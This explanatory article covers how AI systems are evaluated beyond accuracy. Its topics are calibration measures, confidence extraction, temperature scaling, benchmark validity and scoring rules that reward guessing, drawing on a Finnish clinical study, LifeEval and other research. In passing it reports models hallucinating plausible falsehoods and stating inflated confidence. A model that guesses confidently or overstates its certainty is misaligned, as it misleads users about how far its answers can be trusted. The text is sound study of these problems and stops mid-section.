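# Evaluating AI systems beyond accuracy: how calibration, robustness to distribution shift, transfer, sample efficiency and transparency are measured

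## Why judge an AI system by anything other than accuracy?

Evaluating an AI system means finding out how well it does what people want. Most current systems learn from examples. A developer feeds a learning program a large body of text, images or records, called the *training data*, and the program adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples. Those numbers, together with the procedure that turns an input into an output, make up a *model*. To see whether a model has learned anything beyond the examples, evaluators run it on a *test set*, which contains questions with known answers that were kept out of the training data. *Accuracy* is the share of test items the model gets right. A *benchmark* is a test set plus a scoring rule, usually made public so that developers can compare different models on the same items.

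Accuracy is easy to compute and understand, and developers mostly rank their systems by it. But it leaves out most of what happened during the test, including how sure the model was, which items it missed, how much the misses mattered, and whether the items resembled anything the model would encounter in use. Researchers have therefore proposed other *criteria*, which are desired properties of a system described in words, such as "knows when it is likely to be wrong", but these descriptions are difficult to turn into measurements.

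### Two models that read patient records

In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models find facts in patients' files. The files belonged to 183 people in one Finnish hospital region who were undergoing screening, diagnosis or treatment for breast cancer. An oncologist supplied the reference answers to 1,664 questions, such as which breast the tumour was in or whether the patient had drug treatment before surgery. In one version of the test, each model read the whole file and chose from a fixed list of answers. The researchers took the probability the model assigned to its chosen answer as its confidence.

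Meta's Llama-3.1-70B was right 95.7% of the time, and a later version, Llama-3.3-70B, was right 95.0% of the time. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.123 for the first and 0.039 for the second (the next section gives the formula). The difference was even larger between two Google models, Gemma-3-27B and its medical adaptation MedGemma-27B. The last column below is calculated from the study's figures.

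| Model | Right answers | Gap between confidence and accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 95.7% | 0.123 | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 95.0% | 0.039 | 98.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 94.1% | 0.045 | 96.4% |
| MedGemma-27B | 93.7% | 0.193 | 74.4% |

A hospital that chose on accuracy alone would pick Llama-3.1-70B because it answered about 12 more questions correctly out of 1,664, which is a weak reason. Saukkoriipi and colleagues found no statistically significant differences among the top performers when the models wrote their answers freely instead of picking from a list.

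The hospital would give up something in exchange, because its clinicians cannot recheck every answer and need a trustworthy confidence figure to decide which ones to recheck. Suppose they reopen the file whenever confidence falls below 90%. Llama-3.1-70B is right almost 96% of the time but has an average confidence of 83%, so staff would probably reopen many files only to find that the answer was correct. Llama-3.3-70B is overconfident. Its average confidence of 98.8% implies roughly one error in 80 answers, but it made one in 20, so some of its mistakes would pass the 90% threshold and go unchecked. Its confidence is closer to its accuracy than Llama-3.1-70B's is, but overconfidence is more dangerous here. A buyer therefore needs to know whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, and by how much, and an accuracy score shows neither.

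Accuracy also counts every mistake equally. In the free-text version of the test, the automatic grader marked 78 of Llama-3.1-70B's answers wrong. The oncologist reviewed them by hand and found that 15 were correct, 15 were errors of no clinical importance, and 48 were errors that could have affected a patient's care. For 16 of the questions, the model answered correctly under one phrasing but made a clinically significant error under an equivalent one.

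The test set probably makes all of these models look better than they are. The oncologist labelled 1,927 items twice, two months apart, and the researchers discarded the 242 whose labels changed. Presumably many of those came from ambiguous records, where a clinician would most want to know how confident the system is.

### What the other criteria are

*Calibration* is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a system is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration differs from *discrimination*, which is giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. A system that gives every answer 95% confidence and is right 95% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for finding the wrong answers. A system may also *abstain*, which means declining to answer, for example by saying "I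 don't know".

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it is used on. Evaluators call test items *in-distribution* when they come from the same source as the training data and *out-of-distribution* when they come from a different one. Robustness to shift is how well a system maintains its performance on out-of-distribution items. Systems that score well on in-distribution items also tend to score well on out-of-distribution ones, so some researchers look at *effective robustness*, which is accuracy under shift beyond what in-distribution accuracy would predict.

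*Transfer* is the effect of learning one task on performance in another. People often confuse it with robustness to distribution shift, in which the inputs change but the task stays the same. Suppose a model has learned to identify which side of the body a tumour is on from one hospital's records. Running it on another hospital's records, with different forms and abbreviations, tests its robustness to shift. To measure transfer, we could test whether the same training helps it learn to spot dangerous drug combinations. *Sample efficiency* is how little data or experience a system needs to reach a given level of skill.

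*Transparency* is how much is disclosed about how a system is made, tested and used. *Explainability* is how well people can be given true and usable reasons for its outputs. A developer might publish the training data, the model's internal numbers and every test result, and still nobody could explain why the model answered "left breast" for a certain patient. A secretive company might sell a product that gives a reason with each answer. The quality of that reason depends on its *faithfulness*, the degree to which it reports what produced the output. An *interpretable model* avoids this problem because a person can follow its workings without a separate explanation.

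These criteria are useful to different people. Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, distinguish evaluations of the *learner*, the program that turns data into a model, from evaluations of an *application*, a finished model in use alongside people and other software. Sample efficiency and transfer matter mostly to people who build learners. A hospital choosing between two finished models has more use for calibration, robustness and explanations.

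### From a word to a number

To *operationalise* a criterion is to define it by a procedure that yields a number. There are usually several possible procedures, and the choice can change which system wins. The Finnish study contains three that could each count as a test of robustness, and Llama-3.3-70B did best on only the first. That test compared a model's answers to two wordings of the same question. Llama-3.3-70B's answers agreed 97.9% of the time, against 97.7% for Qwen3-30B, a smaller model from the Chinese developer Qwen, and 97.3% for Llama-3.1-70B. The second compared results on the shortest quarter of patient files with results on the longest. Llama-3.3-70B fell 4.0 points, Llama-3.1-70B 2.6 and Qwen3-30B 1.6, although the quarters held different patients, so length may not be the whole cause. The third stored the model's internal numbers at lower precision to save memory. At 8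 bits per number, Qwen3-30B lost less than a point of accuracy, while both Llama models fell from about 95% to below 66%.

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the property it is named after. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers cannot directly observe traits such as personality. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) illustrate it with GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school mathematics problems. GSM8K is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning by asking for short answers to word problems and scoring the share that exactly match the reference answers. They judge it a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics, but are more cautious about treating the score as a measure of general logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic. Models do markedly worse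 on newly written problems of the same kind, which suggests that GSM8K problems had leaked into training data and raised the scores.

That example comes from a systematic review by Bean and colleagues, who started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a small language model, GPT-4o mini, screened out the clearly unsuitable ones. Twenty-nine expert reviewers examined the remaining 522 and kept 445, each of which introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models. For every paper, they recorded how it defined the property it set out to measure, what tasks it used to measure it, how it scored the answers and what evidence it offered for its claims.

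Most papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and in 12.3% every test item came from data that was easy to get. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the rest cannot tell whether one model's lead over another is real or due to chance. Just over half (53.4%) presented some evidence of construct validity, which means evidence that a benchmark measures what its name claims. Readers have to take that on trust for the others.

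The review's figures are less precise than their decimals suggest. In a sample of 46 papers that were each read by two reviewers, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also missed benchmarks that companies release without going through a conference. Still, the shortfalls are large enough that moderate disagreement among reviewers is unlikely to account for them.

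A paper's arguments for its own validity are one kind of evidence, and agreement between tests with the same name is another. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight benchmarks with unreliable or uninformative rankings, and compared how the rest ranked the models. Safety benchmarks that share a label, such as "bias" or "refusal" (declining harmful requests), often ranked the models quite differently, with correlations frequently near zero or negative. Among ability benchmarks, those for "reasoning" agreed with one another, but they agreed about as well with those for "knowledge", so the two labels do not distinguish two measurable abilities.

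Desai and colleagues studied what predicts that two benchmarks will rank models alike. Sharing a scoring format (multiple choice, exact match, or a second language model acting as judge) had about twice the weight of testing the same concept. For example, accuracy rankings on BBQ, a bias benchmark, resembled rankings on reasoning benchmarks more than rankings on other bias benchmarks. A typical BBQ item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, asks who is strong, and offers "not answerable" as the correct choice. A model might pick John because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report with a new model.

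Weak agreement does not prove that the tests are bad. Desai and colleagues say that "bias" may cover several largely unrelated properties, and their analysis does not remove the general ability that raises a model's scores on nearly everything. Some labels also held up well. A benchmark of over-refusal (turning down harmless requests) agreed far more closely with its own group than with any group of ability tests.

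### How often anyone measures the other criteria

The best counts of what AI evaluations measure come from medicine. *A Systematic Review of Testing and Evaluation of Healthcare Applications*, an April 2024 preprint by Bedi, Liu and colleagues, covered 519 studies of language models in health care published between January 2022 and February 2024. JAMA published the review in January 2025 as *Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models*. By the preprint's count, 95.4% of the studies measured accuracy, 14.8% measured robustness, and 1.2% (about six studies) measured calibration or uncertainty. Only 5% used data from real patient care; the others relied on material such as examination questions and invented cases.

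The reviewers assigned these labels mainly from titles and abstracts, with help from GPT-4, so they could have missed an evaluation that mentioned calibration only in its results section. Bedi and colleagues also define calibration loosely, as how uncertain or underconfident a model is, and illustrate it with a single answer about diabetes that has a confidence score of 0.3. Calibration can only be measured across many answers. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* (2025), a later review of eye-care studies, used the same framework but defined calibration as the match between predicted confidence and actual correctness. It also widened robustness to include giving the same answer when a question is repeated. A model run with its randomness switched off always passes that test, even if a typing error in the question would change its answer.

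In a second large count, *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (2026), Matsuoka, Takahashi and colleagues classified 247 studies from a search in January 2025. They found accuracy in 57.9%, robustness in 6.9% and explainability in 6.1%. The lower figure for accuracy does not show that habits have changed since the earlier review, because Matsuoka and colleagues included only studies with numerical results they could score, and sorted them by a scheme taken from Japanese guidelines for business. The scheme has no category for calibration. It Includes "readability" and "transparency" under explainability, though a readable passage can be wrong about why the system produced its answer, so 6.1% probably overstates the share of studies that tested explanations in the sense defined above. The broader review *Large language models in healthcare* (2026) also found that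 only a minority of studies reported calibration.

Hutchinson and colleagues examined 200 papers from conferences on language processing, computer vision and medical imaging between 2017 and 2021. Of the 195 that evaluated a model, 175 used test data from the same distribution as the training data and 53 used other data; some used both. Thirty-one reported statistical significance and 26 gave error bars. The papers predate today's chatbots, so these counts may not hold for current practice.

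Their main argument does not depend on the date. Research papers, they found, judge models by a narrow set of measures, and to get from an accuracy score to "this model is fit for use" one has to accept six assumptions together:

- Only the consequences of using the model matter, and not how its makers obtained the data or treated the people who labelled it.
- The model's surroundings reduce to inputs and correct answers, and the model itself to its predictions, without its confidence.
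- Once the model has answered, the input no longer matters, so nobody need ask whether errors cluster in certain groups or situations.
- Benefits and harms to different people fit on one numerical scale.
- All errors are equally bad.
- The test data resemble what the model will meet in use.

The Finnish study gives reason to doubt several of these assumptions, since 48 of the 63 real errors were serious and its two models' confidence was wrong in opposite directions. Each of the other criteria drops one or two of the assumptions. Disclosure about how a system was made addresses the first, calibration and explanations address the second, and tests under distribution shift address the last. But Hutchinson and colleagues add that an evaluator can drop the last assumption in a robustness test and keep the other five, for example by testing a model on new data but still counting right answers.

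## How can a system's confidence be checked against its results?

To check a system's confidence, an evaluator needs to know how confident the system was in each answer and whether the answer was right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that most current benchmarks can already supply both. The answer key shows whether an answer is right. Measuring confidence takes more care, because the several ways to get it from a language model often give different results.

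### Where the confidence figure comes from

A language model writes text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Before writing each token, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, so one measure of its confidence in an answer is the probability it gave to each of the answer's tokens. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the product is 0.648. Long answers get low products simply because they are long, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead, which here is the cube root of 0.648, or about 0.87.

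The probability a model gives to the tokens of its answer applies to one particular wording. "Left breast" and "the left side" may be the same answer, but each wording takes probability away from the other, so both can get a middling probability even when the model almost never names the other side. The probability also depends on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, collected the answers of five open models to four sets of questions, held those answers fixed, and measured their token probabilities after different prompts. The average was 0.149 after the question alone and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers, which asked for a best guess and a probability. The models looked underconfident in 18 of the 20 pairings of model and question set with the question alone, and overconfident in all 20 with the longer prompt.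 Most of the change came from the instruction in the prompt, presumably because a chatbot is unlikely to open with a two-word answer unless it is told to be brief.

Token probabilities are a less useful measure of confidence when a model reasons in writing before it answers. Once the model has written that the answer should be C, the letter C is almost certain to come next, however weak the reasoning was. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. Some companies also withhold token probabilities, and the team could get none from OpenAI's o3 and only those of the five most probable tokens from GPT-4o.

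An evaluator can instead ask the model to state the probability that its answer is correct. This works with any chatbot and gives the figure that a user would see. But the stated percentage is generated text and may have little to do with the chance that the answer is correct. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small models (3 to 9 billion parameters) report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are correct. Kim and Kang gave models ready-made answers to rate and found that stated confidence barely distinguished correct answers from plausible wrong ones and changed with how a correct answer was written. The wording of the request also matters, and *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) cites broad evaluations in which no single way of asking was always best.

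The confidence figures that models state also cluster on round numbers. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a hybrid method that avoids this. The model's stated confidence begins with "0.", and the researchers read the probability the model gives each possible next digit. If the model puts 60% on 8 and 40% on 9, and each digit counts as the midpoint of its range (0.85 for 8 and 0.95 for 9), the confidence is 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.89.

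Agreement across repeated answers is a third source of confidence scores. The evaluator asks the same question many times with the model's randomness switched on, groups the answers by meaning so that paraphrases count together, and takes a group's share as the confidence in that answer. If 16 of 20 replies name the left breast, the confidence is 80%. Jawad and Caragea (2026), in *CaliDist*, report that this takes 10 to 40 runs per question and object that it tests a model only against its own randomness. A model that picked up a false fact in training may repeat it 20 times out of 20. They instead add misleading hints to the question, such as a claim that Wikipedia gives a different answer, and lower the confidence if the model's answer or its confidence shifts. Across seven classification benchmarks and six models, this cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 23 points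 to 7.

None of the three sources of confidence is clearly best. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared them on GPT-4.1-mini. It measured token probability as the chance that the model called its own answer "True". On 50 graduate-level science questions, agreement had the highest correlation with being right (0.31, against 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for token probability), but stated confidence worked best for deciding which answers to withhold. With only 50 questions, chance could explain all of these differences. The model also got nearly all of 50 competition mathematics problems wrong. The researchers could extract a stated confidence for only three of those problems, and it averaged 0.92.

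### Three scores for the same hundred answers

Suppose a system answers 100 questions, 50 at 90% confidence and 50 at 60%. It gets 35 of the 90% answers right, which is 70%, so its stated confidence is 20 points too high. It gets 30 of the 60% answers right, which matches its stated confidence.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average size of this gap. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, compares accuracy with average confidence in each bin, and weights each gap by the bin's share of the answers:

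ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total. For this system the sum is 0.5 × |0.70 − 0.90| + 0.5 × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.10, so its confidence is off by ten percentage points on average. The previous section reported this kind of gap for the Finnish hospital's models. ECE doesn't show whether confidence is too high or too low, so researchers often also report *overconfidence*, which is average confidence minus accuracy. Here it is 75% minus 65%, or ten percentage points.

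The *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts, works on single answers and needs no bins:

Brier = (1/N) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better. At 90% confidence, a right answer adds 0.01 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.81. At 60%, a right answer adds 0.16 and a wrong one adds 0.36. The total for the 100 answers is 24.5, which gives a score of 0.245. A system that gave every answer 50% confidence would score 0.25, which is only slightly worse.

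*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = Pr(confidence when right > confidence when wrong) + ½ Pr(the two are equal)

The example has 65 right answers and 35 wrong ones, which make 2,275 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. In 700 of these pairs the right answer has the higher confidence (35 right at 90%, times 20 wrong at 60%), and in 1,125 the two are tied. AUROC counts each tie as half, so it is (700 + 562.5) / 2,275, or about 0.555, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

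Two other systems give the same answers as the original. One states 65% confidence every time. The other states the original's confidence levels, with 90% corrected to 70%.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or 60% | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.555 |
| Always 65% | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.5 |
| 70% or 60% | 0 | 0.225 | 0.555 |

The system that always says 65% has no discrimination, but its ECE is zero and its Brier score is 0.2275, which is better than the original system's 0.245. Compared with always saying 65%, the original system lowers its score by 0.0025 by separating a group in which 70% of answers are right from one in which 60% are, but raises it by 0.02 by overstating its confidence in the better group. Correcting the stated 90% to 70% removes the 0.02 increase and keeps the 0.0025 reduction, giving a score of 0.225. AUROC stays the same because the correction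 doesn't change the order of the answers.

An evaluator therefore has to report calibration and discrimination separately. ECE alone cannot distinguish the last two systems in the table, AUROC alone cannot distinguish the first from the last, and the Brier score combines both properties in one number. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful in deployment because it ignores whether stated confidence matches accuracy, but how much this matters depends on the use. A clinic with time to recheck half of the system's answers only needs to know which half is less certain. If it instead rechecks every answer below 90% confidence, it needs answers given 90% confidence to be correct about 90% of the time.

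The Brier score has one advantage over ECE, which is that it is a *proper scoring rule*: a system gets its best expected score by reporting the true probability that it is right. Suppose an answer has a chance q of being right and the system reports p. The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on p, so the score is lowest when p equals q, and any other report adds (p − q)². If the true chance is 70%, reporting 70% gives an average score of 0.21 and reporting 90% gives 0.25. If the score used the absolute difference between confidence and outcome instead of the square, reporting 70% would give 0.42 and reporting 100% would give 0.30, so a system would score better by overstating its confidence. ECE is not proper either, since a system can reach zero by reporting its overall accuracy for every answer, which doesn't show users which answers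 are more likely to be correct.

### How bins, small samples and averages distort ECE

Wide bins can hide errors. If the system in the example got 40 of its 60%-confidence answers right instead of 30, it would be 20 points underconfident in that half of its answers and 20 points overconfident in the other half. With bins ten points wide, ECE would be 0.20. With a single bin from 50% to 100%, average confidence and accuracy would both be 75%, and ECE would be zero. Researchers have no fixed convention for choosing bins. Kim and Kang use 10, while Michael and colleagues add an eleventh for answers at exactly 100%, so ECE values from different papers are not strictly comparable.

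Narrow bins contain few answers, so chance alone can make a system look miscalibrated. If a perfectly calibrated system has ten answers in a bin at 70% confidence, the share it gets right will differ from 70% by about 11 points on average. With 1,000 answers in the bin, the average difference is about one point. ECE ignores the sign of each gap, so these differences do not cancel across bins, and a small test makes a well-calibrated system look worse than it is.

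How much the method of calculating calibration error matters depends on the size of the test. In Kim and Kang's question sets, which had 734 to 1,155 items, it mattered far less than how the evaluator obtained the confidence. Switching among four methods changed the difference between token and stated confidence by 0.005 to 0.027, while changing the prompt changed it by 0.287.

ECE can hide errors that differ between subgroups, however much data is used, because it groups answers by confidence regardless of subject. Michael and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3 was on average 64% confident and 35% accurate on logic puzzles from the American law-school admission test, but 73% confident and 95% accurate on reading questions from the SAT, the college admission test. Averaging the two with equal weight gives 68% confidence and 65% accuracy, which looks close to calibrated even though the model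 was overconfident on one test and underconfident on the other. Computing the error for each subgroup that matters to the user avoids this problem, but chance affects the results more in smaller groups.

### Correcting confidence with a temperature

If a system is consistently overconfident, its developers can lower its confidence after training. The standard method comes from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, who found that image classifiers had grown more accurate than those of a decade earlier but less well calibrated. On a set of small photographs in 100 categories, a 5-layer network of an older design had an ECE of 4.85%, and a 110-layer network had one of 16.53%. Their correction, *temperature scaling*, has four steps:

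1. Leave the trained model as it is. For each input, it produces a raw score, called a *logit*, for every possible answer.
2. Divide all the logits by one positive number T, the temperature, and then convert them to probabilities in the usual way: pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T), where zₖ is the logit of answer k.
3. On held-out examples with known answers, find the T that minimises the average of −log(probability given to the correct answer). This is also a proper scoring rule.
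4. Use that T for every later input.

Suppose three possible answers have logits of 4, 2 and 1. With T = 1 (no correction), their probabilities are 84%, 11% and 4%. With T = 2, they are 63%, 23% and 14%. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. Dividing by a positive number never changes which logit is largest, so the top answer and the accuracy stay the same. Temperature scaling does little to improve discrimination. With only two possible answers, it cannot change how the system ranks its answers by confidence, so AUROC stays the same.

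Temperature scaling cut the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. Guo and colleagues tested 19 combinations of network and dataset, and ECE fell in all but one, a set of news articles where it was already below 1%. A more flexible correction with thousands of adjustable numbers fitted the held-out examples too closely and raised the same network's ECE to 25.49%.

These results rest on an assumption, stated by Guo and colleagues, that the held-out examples come from the same distribution as the test. A classifier built for one task may meet this assumption, but people ask a chatbot about anything. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the assumption fails in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*. They tested four open models on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and general knowledge. All four had been trained on human preferences, which tends to make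 models overconfident (the next section explains why). They fitted the temperature once on questions of the same kind and once on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and responses. The table gives ECE, with the fitted temperature in brackets. The uncorrected figures come from the Alpaca comparison.

| Model | Uncorrected | Fitted on similar questions | Fitted on Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
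| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.022 (2.18) | 0.251 (0.53) |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.029 (1.42) | 0.095 (0.85) |
| OLMo 2-7B | 0.112 | 0.059 (1.98) | 0.061 (1.48) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.056 (6.44) | 0.274 (2.00) |

The correction worked well on familiar material, but with the temperature from Alpaca, two of the four models ended up worse calibrated than with no correction. This happened because Llama and Vicuna needed their confidence lowered on the exam questions, but the temperature that best fit Alpaca was below 1, which raised their confidence. Alpaca is very unlike a multiple-choice exam, so this is a severe test, and a developer who fitted the temperature on a broad mixture of questions might do better.

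Jin and colleagues propose CALM, which retrains the model instead of correcting it afterwards. CALM learns a separate adjustment for every token in the model's vocabulary to make the model's probabilities less concentrated, while ordinary training keeps its answers accurate. When they trained on Alpaca and tested on the exam questions, CALM had a lower ECE than temperature scaling on three of the four models, with values between 0.038 and 0.105. On familiar material, temperature scaling was better for all four models.

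CALM also lacks the guarantee that accuracy will not change. Mistral's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6%, and the tuning procedure would have allowed a loss of up to a fifth. The ECE results for two models are unstable. Mistral's ECE averaged 0.149 over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.121, so the single-run figure of 0.082 was partly luck. In a test on 300 open-ended trivia questions, with confidence measured by agreement across 20 replies, CALM lowered the average error only slightly, from 0.085 to 0.067.

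Temperature scaling also requires the model's logits. If a model is available only as a chat service, users usually have to rely on the confidence expressed in its replies.

### LifeEval, a test with adjustable difficulty

Michael and colleagues studied stated confidence in 11 models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They preregistered their planned analyses and list where they departed from the plan. Five of the models were *reasoning models*, which their makers market for working through problems step by step, and six were ordinary chat models. Each answered five sets of questions on general knowledge, science, logic, reading and life expectancy. In a sixth set, the models rated ready-made answers, about half of them false.

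On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. This nine-point gap depends on the mix of tests, because the models were overconfident on the hard ones and mostly underconfident on the easy ones. Psychologists have long found the same *hard-easy effect* in people. However, a logic test and a reading test differ in much more than difficulty, which makes comparing them a problem.

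LifeEval is designed to vary difficulty while keeping everything else the same. A typical question says that an American man has lived to at least 25, then asks how old he will be when he dies and how likely that guess is to be within five years of the truth. Other versions change the sex, the starting age, or the margin, which can be 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The researchers calculate the correct probability from the US Social Security Administration's life tables. For each age within the margin, they multiply the chance of surviving to that age by the chance of dying at it, then add up the results. This lets them compare a stated confidence with a known probability on every question, without first collecting many answers given with similar confidence.

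With a margin of one year, the models' guesses had a 9.6% chance of being right, and their average stated confidence was 34.2%. With a margin of 20 years, the chance was 92.0% and the confidence 80.5%. The models' confidence rose as the task got easier, but less than their accuracy did. Noise may account for part of this, because if confidence follows accuracy only loosely, a change in difficulty will affect accuracy more than confidence. Michael and colleagues regard this as the simplest explanation of the effect in people.

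The models differed far more in calibration than in the quality of their guesses. On average, Claude Haiku 3's guesses had a 53.0% chance of being right and Gemini 2.5 Pro's had 53.8%, while the best possible guesses would have had 56.8%. But Claude Haiku 3's ECE was 0.267 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 0.025. Claude Haiku 3's confidence barely changed with difficulty. The reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037, and the chat models 0.150.

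Some of the reasoning models' advantage may come from memory, since the life tables are public. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4, itself one of the 11 models tested, look for signs of this in the written reasoning. It found strong evidence that models had recalled specific table values in about 71% of responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, half of o3's, and none of Claude Haiku 3's. The hard-easy effect remained when the researchers removed every suspect response, but each of those three reasoning models then had only 35 to 45 questions left. Claude Sonnet 3.7 provides better evidence because it kept 692 questions and still had an ECE of 0.037.

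All 11 models date from 2024 or 2025, and their makers have since released newer ones. Those companies' own documents provide little help in updating the results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found scores on dozens of benchmarks but no measure of calibration.

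## Does rewarding accuracy make systems overconfident?

Developers who compete on accuracy have a reason to build systems that always answer. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A system with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. Guessing raises the expected score whenever the system has any chance of being right.

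Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use this argument to explain why language models still produce *hallucinations*, plausible falsehoods presented as fact. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. They trace such errors to the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. No pattern links a person to a birthday, so the model can only learn birthdays it has seen, preferably more than once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect the model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays after this stage.

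Later training could teach the model to abstain on such questions. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is difficult because developers choose and tune models using scores that count abstaining as failure. Of ten popular benchmarks they checked, nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10, but under its instructions "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

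This argument explains guessing better than it explains overconfidence. A system could answer every question and honestly report 10% confidence in its weakest guesses without lowering its score, because accuracy scores don't depend on stated confidence. We need experiments to determine whether training for accuracy also inflates confidence.

### A penalty for wrong answers

Some examinations, including older versions of the American SAT, discourage guessing by deducting points for errors. Suppose a wrong answer costs L points, a right one earns 1, and abstaining earns 0. A system with a chance p of being right can expect p − (1 − p)L points from answering. This is above zero when p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence threshold t, the evaluator sets L/(1 + L) equal to t, which gives

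L = t / (1 − t)

The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for the 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3.)

Suppose system A answers all of 100 questions, while system B abstains on 30.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Score at t = 0.5 | Score at t = 0.75 | Score at t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | 20 | −60 | −300 |
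| B | 56 | 14 | 30 | 56% | 42 | 14 | −70 |

A is more accurate than B but scores lower at all three thresholds. If the two systems give the same answers to the 70 questions that B attempts, A's 30 extra answers include 4 right and 26 wrong. Those answers raise A's score only if the penalty for an error is less than 4/26 of a point, which corresponds to a threshold of about 13%. At a threshold of 90%, even B would score higher by abstaining on every question, because only 80% of its answers are right.

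Two OpenAI models show the same pattern on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answers almost all of them and gets more than three-quarters wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains, yet its accuracy is slightly lower. When the question stated how the answer would be scored, GPT-5-mini became the more accurate of the two. o4-mini therefore ranked higher originally because it guessed more readily, rather than because it knew more.

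### What training does to confidence

In the first stage of training, a model's score depends on the probability it gave to the text that came next. This is a proper scoring rule, so if the first of two possible answers is right 60% of the time on similar questions, the model scores best by giving the answers probabilities of 60% and 40%.

In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces answers, a grader rewards some of them, and training makes the rewarded ones more probable. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the first right 60% of the time and the second 40%, and a right answer earns 1 point. If the model gives the first answer with probability x, its expected reward is 0.6x + 0.4(1 − x), or 0.4 + 0.2x. The expected reward is highest when x is 1, meaning the model always gives the first answer even though it is right only 60% of the time. Training on human preferences has the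 same tendency, because always producing the answer that raters prefer increases the reward. Developers often add a term that keeps the model close to its starting point, which weakens the effect.

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) compares reinforcement learning with *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model directly on the correct answers. The study used Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on two tasks, answering commonsense questions and deciding whether a prompt is safe. For each task, the models were trained on 500 examples and tested on one dataset from the same source (CommonsenseQA or OpenAI Moderation) and one from a different source (OpenBookQA or XSTest). Models trained with reinforcement learning wrote out their reasoning before answering, while those trained with supervised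 fine-tuning answered immediately. Confidence was the probability the model assigned to the answer token. The table shows accuracy, then ECE, both in percentage points and averaged over the three model sizes.

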